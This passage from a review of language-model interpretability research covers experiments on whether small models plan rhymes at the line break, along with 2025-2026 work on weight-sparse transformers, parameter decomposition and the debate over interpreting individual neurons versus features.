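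| Model and CLT | Injected word | Steered lines that open with it | Lines ending in its rhyme group, unsteered | The same, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | "around" | 703 of 720 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | "can" | 366 of 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | "that" | 470 of 540 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | "myself" | 1 of 180 | 0 | 2 |

Steering strongly affected the first word of the line but had almost no effect on the last. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," starts with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

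Part of the rise from 21 to 38 in Gemma comes from lines that end in "around" itself. Without those lines, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance, so the rise may not show even a small effect on the rhyme. When Jacopin excludes every line containing "around", the count falls from 17 to 0, and he concludes that steering removes the model's own rhymes in "-ound". I don't think this follows, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around". That leaves only 17 lines, and at the unsteered rate we would expect fewer than one of them to end in "-ound".

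The main result doesn't depend on the strict counts. The samples were large enough to detect a change of rhyme if it occurred in about 6% of Gemma's lines with the smaller CLT, or in 1% to 5% of lines in the other three cases. In Haiku, the line ended with an injected word 70% of the time.

But this is probably not a fair test of the plan. Injecting "green" at the line break made Haiku end its line with the word, not begin with it, so that feature must do something other than promote the word as the next token. Jacopin's features promote a word as the next token, which after a line break is the first word of the line. Injecting a feature of that kind into Haiku might well make it start its line with "Green" too.

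### Swapping the whole activation

Jacopin's last experiment avoids this problem by not using features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each poem. He ran Gemma 2 2B on both and copied the entire residual stream at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer. Gemma then wrote the fourth line.

This is activation patching, which doesn't require a CLT or choosing features and a steering strength. Gemma computed the new activation while processing a nearly identical poem. If that activation contained a plan for the other rhyme, the swap would carry the plan over in whatever form the model stores it. A null result therefore can't be due to choosing the wrong features.

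With the swap, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it. A difference this small could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). Copying one layer at a time changed 10 lines. Between 28% and 30% of lines kept the original rhyme, with or without the swap.

Jacopin calculated that the test could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines. Gemma rhymes in fewer than a third of its lines here, so even a perfect transfer of the plan would have changed the rhyme in only about that share of them. The test could therefore have missed a plan that controls up to roughly 5% of the rhymes, but not one that controls most of them.

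The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contain some record of the last word. The swap made the fourth line start with the other poem's rhyming word in 33 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Gemma seems to use this record a little to choose the next word, but not noticeably to choose the rhyme.

Several controls suggest that the experiment worked as intended:

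- Replacing an activation with itself changed nothing.
- Copying from a poem that ended in a different word with the same rhyme had no clear effect on how often Gemma rhymed.
- Copying a position from before the poems differ changed nothing, as it should. An earlier version of the software had failed this check, which led Jacopin to a bug.

Like the failed patches in larger models, the swap leaves the last word of the third line in place, so the line break might still contribute a little to the rhyme in a normal run. But a similar swap did change the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, even though the last word was still in place there too. So the method can detect a plan at the line break in a model that relies on one.

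This test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on these prompts. However, Ma and Rui had already run a similar swap on couplets in small Llama and Qwen3 models. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model, a swap at the line break produced the other rhyme 2% of the time, compared with 59% for a swap at the last word of the first line. The result for Qwen3 0.6B is less informative, since neither swap had much effect (7% and 1%).

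### Transcoder, strength and feature

The steering results varied enormously with choices that papers often treat as details. In Qwen3 0.6B, with the same poem and the same target word, steering raised the target's probability to at most 0.009 with one CLT and 0.0000015 with another. Across all seven combinations, steering multiplied the target's probability by anywhere from about 4 to nearly 10 million. Jacopin attributes most of this variation to the CLTs rather than the models.

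The best steering strength was 25 for Gemma and Llama. For one of the Qwen3 combinations it was only 1, and stronger steering worked less well. Lindsey and colleagues did not report the best strength for the couplet.

The choice of injected feature mattered most. With one CLT for Qwen3 0.6B, Jacopin first injected the top feature of the rhyme group, which made the target word 3.5 times as likely. Injecting the feature closest to the word itself made it 33,860 times as likely. For a different rhyme, the broader feature worked about three times better than the specific one. Even after the 33,860-fold increase, the word's probability was only 0.009, so he recommends reporting the probabilities themselves.

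### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku might be different

Model size is the most obvious explanation. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of his models. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size in Qwen3, but even the largest model they tested, with 14 billion weights, mostly retrieved the rhyme sound late in the line. Models within the Gemma 2 family have fewer differences besides size. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in the 9-billion-weight version, but the effect was not pronounced in the 2-billion-weight version, which Jacopin also tested.

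Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't use the line break either. Whatever leads a model to keep its plan there seems to depend on its design or training as well. (Claude Opus 4.6, where editing a description of the line break changed the rhyme about half the time, fits either explanation.)

The steering results depend heavily on how Jacopin found his features. Steering with them had no effect at the last word of the third line, yet Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme from the equivalent word in the same Gemma and Llama models. His features evidently failed at a position from which the rhyme can be changed, so we can learn little from their failure at the line break. This objection does not apply to the swap, so the swap is by far the best evidence in the study.

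Nainani and colleagues got a similar result for Gemma with a search that started from the output. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the original line about the carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They collected about 26,000 sparse-autoencoder features that accounted for most of the model's preference for "habit". Some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them earlier did not change the words leading up to it. They concluded that Gemma improvised the rhyme.

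Their method still identifies a plan by the words a feature promotes, so it can miss plans for one of the same reasons as Jacopin's search. But it can find plans in this model. In 13 of 60 programming tasks, features for a later token met their definition of planning. For example, in code that sorts a list by the second item of each entry, the model wrote a comma partly because it was going to write the index "1" several tokens later. A model of this size can apparently plan when writing some code without planning this couplet.

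Jacopin tested base models on four-line poems, whereas Haiku is a chat model and completed a couplet. The difference in training could matter, because Maar and colleagues found that instruction tuning strengthens planning. But in the experiment by Nainani and colleagues, Gemma showed no sign of a plan for the original couplet even after instruction tuning, which also makes the prompts a less likely explanation. That result covers only one prompt, and nobody has given Haiku Jacopin's four-line poems.

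Jacopin describes his findings as a boundary condition for the Haiku result, not a refutation of it. In his models and with these CLTs, the position that controls the rhyme is next to the rhyme. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the models improvise. After reviewers objected, he kept improvisation as the simplest explanation but stopped presenting it as a finding, because his evidence for it is that he found no plan. He now wants to find the smallest model in which all three claims hold. The swap could help, because it works on any model with published weights, even if no one has trained a CLT for it.

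## November 2025 to November 2026: explanations built from the model's own neurons and weights

Many of the doubts about the attribution graph for "rabbit" come from its cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can skip steps that Haiku performs and leaves part of each MLP's output unexplained. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that a transcoder's functions differ in form from the network's own. This makes it hard to say which weights produce a behaviour, or to predict what editing them would do.

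An explanation in terms of the model's own parts cannot go wrong in that way. Apart from a constant in some models, an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n w_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is a fixed vector of weights. The MLPs' contribution to the difference between the logits of "rabbit" and "habit" is therefore exactly the sum of the individual neurons' contributions. People can still mislabel a neuron or overlook one that matters, and a plain model with 7 billion weights has about 524,000 neurons.

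### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to explain. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons, and a person can follow each connection.

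They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything outside it held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

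The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and nine connections, so it can be described completely. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is active for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark. Unlike the graph for "rabbit", this circuit shows why the head attends where it does.

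Another circuit closes nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit to the original examples.

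A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day to work out. For harder tasks, the concepts were still somewhat spread out.

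A sparse model's circuit also doesn't show how any other model does the task. To connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, Gao and colleagues trained it alongside the ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. But a bridged sparse model is another trained substitute, so researchers would have to check whether it takes the same steps as the ordinary model.

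*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition takes a finished model and divides its weights into parts with narrower functions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested an earlier version on toy models. The 2026 version, from the interpretability company Goodfire, works on a small language model. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

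$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta$$

A subcomponent measures how far its input points in the direction $V_c$ and outputs the direction $U_c$ scaled by that amount. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the original weights that the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ always add up to the original weights.

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Training looks for one in which the model needs only a few subcomponents at any token. An additional small network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The method then runs the model with altered weights:

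$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{T} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay in full, and one with an importance of 0 can be partly or completely removed. Training pushes the importances down and penalises any change in the model's output, both for random values of $m$ and for values found by searching for those that change the output the most.

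Searching for harmful combinations of removals can detect subcomponents whose effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent raises the logit of "rabbit" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together could wrongly classify both as unused. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, and the search would find this.

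Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about a hundredth the size of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Of 38,912 possible subcomponents, training left 9,972 in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at a given token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of its weights. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

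| Weights in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

So the subcomponents judged important leave out much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. Searching longer for harmful combinations also did far more damage. After 20 steps the model still wrote partly sensible text, but after 160 steps its output bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is not necessarily desirable, but the result shows that some of the "unimportant" subcomponents do matter in certain combinations.

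Unlike transcoders, this method also works for attention. In the second layer, for example, one subcomponent of the query weights responds to certain forms of verbs like "to be". Together with a subcomponent of the key weights, it detects when such a verb follows the word "it". Many of the attention subcomponents span several heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have missed them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they edited its weights by hand to change its predictions about emotions. These tests use the original network, but training determines how its weights are split into subcomponents, and a trained network estimates which subcomponents matter. A mistake in the split or the estimates could produce a misleading explanation, even when the subcomponents add up exactly to the model's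 weights.

### Neurons after all?

Neurons need no such training, but most researchers had stopped interpreting them individually because many respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts share neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced superposition, using the example of a car signal spread over dog neurons. He now writes that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

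Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3 32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

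Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new uses one step at a time during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think the neuron combined them arbitrarily. But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so the explanation is convincing only if researchers have watched the neuron change in that order. Cammarata says he has watched this happen, and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

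His most direct evidence against superposition comes from image models. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the essay, he cut one layer of an image classifier from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Superposition predicts that each of the ten would respond to unrelated patterns. Instead, each responded to a broader but still recognisable category, such as curves at any angle. The experiment does test superposition, but a layer that detects curves may have little need to mix unrelated concepts, so the result may not apply to a language model, which has many more concepts to store.

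### Testing descriptions of neurons

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports systematic experiments on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

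They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated roles.

AI agents studied the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A model that had read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, so a rough idea of the topic may often have been enough.
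- A model predicted the neuron's activity token by token from the description. Using these predictions in place of the real activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at least where the neuron was strongly active.
- Agents used descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the hardest to pass with a vague description. All three tests work best on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that the model also depends most on these activations.

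### The neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge a neuron mainly by what it adds to the output and less by which texts activate it. Their study comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers have done much of the work on features.

One of their examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. By the usual standard, it mixes two concepts, because the topics are otherwise unrelated. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

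In this model, as in most recent ones, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of its input:

$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(v_n \cdot x)$$

The first reading acts as a gate, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second reading can have either sign. With invented numbers, a gate reading of 3 and a second reading of −2 give an activation of about −5.7, so the neuron adds 5.7 times the vector $-w_n$. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, and $-w_n$ promotes "John", so someone who looked only at the texts with its highest activations would miss what it does.

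Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrow claim, because a neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative never adds both at once, so it would not count. The word "John" can also refer to two different people, which hardly matters for explaining why a model wrote a particular token but does matter for finding out which John the model represents.

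They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts are less localised. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

The labels depend on the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation generally promotes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy token positions distort the average used to compute this lens, so errors in the lens may make some labels wrong. The labels are still useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well with single neurons' output vectors as with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than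 trained classifiers.

### The case for features

The first published replies questioned how general Goodfire's numbers are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the removal of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% in each. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

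The same study found that the Qwen model in Goodfire's experiments looks less sparse when one counts its shared expert, which is always active and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%, though 12% is enough if one ranks all the neurons together.

For comparison, Haiku's largest CLT averages 235 active features per token. The two numbers measure different things, because the CLT reconstructs the MLPs imperfectly and Haiku is a different model. Even so, comparing them shows why researchers might accept a substitute's errors. But an explanation of one word can leave out most of the neurons or features, because it doesn't have to preserve every prediction.

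*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection, about the texts used for testing. It argues that an explanation is most valuable on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, prompts that set a new pattern, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works on typical text could fail on these.

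Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made the fullest recent case for features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which appeared before Cammarata's essay. They argue that a neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context, so its weights don't have one meaning. They add that even perfect features would have some strong connections that are useless or even harmful, like the accidental ones between CLT features, because all features share one residual stream. Neurons share it too, so a large weight between two clearly labelled neurons doesn't prove that the connection does anything useful either.

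In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between. She expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, where overlap would cause too much noise. As evidence, she points out that parameter decomposition, a method she helped develop, found fewer subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. The 67-million-weight model has 12,288 neurons, which is more than its total number of subcomponents in use, including those in attention. However, a decomposition that missed rarely used parts would also give a low count.

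If Linsefors is right, neurons would be good units for describing what an MLP computes, but researchers would still need features or something similar to describe what the residual stream holds at the line break. The experiments so far support the claim that many neurons have a describable role when they are strongly active, but not yet Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate study.

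### What neurons would have to show about the couplet

A non-exhaustive search for work published up to December 2026 found no study that traces a rhyme or a poem through single neurons or weight components. But researchers have traced parts of rhyming to attention heads, which are also the model's own components. One head in a small Llama model copies the sound of a word, and five heads in Gemma 3 27B bring the rhyme sound to the line break. The next step, from a sound to candidate words, probably happens in the MLPs, so studying neurons could help explain it.

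Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for the experiment, since its weights are public and its activations at the line break affect the rhyme. A researcher could give it the line about the carrot and list the neurons at the line break whose outputs promote possible last words for the next line. If the promoted words include the one Gemma goes on to write, Gemma may be planning a particular word there. If the neurons promote only a range of words with the right sound, Gemma may just be storing the rhyme sound for later.

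Switching off the neurons for the chosen word should then change the ending and, if the model planned that word, some of the words before it. A neuron's two readings are sums over everything that earlier parts of the model have written to the residual stream, so the researcher could also measure how much "carrot" and "grab it" each contribute to those readings. Lindsey and colleagues did not describe a path from "carrot" to "rabbit", so this measurement would fill a gap in their account.

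Neurons alone could not explain why the model retrieves the word only when it is due, because the timing depends on attention. Parameter decomposition could in principle identify the weights responsible, but Gemma 3 27B is about 400 times the size of the model on which the method has worked.

A plan might also be in the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed. Very little ordinary text is verse, so a model could lose its ability to rhyme with hardly any increase in its average loss. To check, one could remove the weak activations while the model writes a few hundred couplets and count how many still rhyme.
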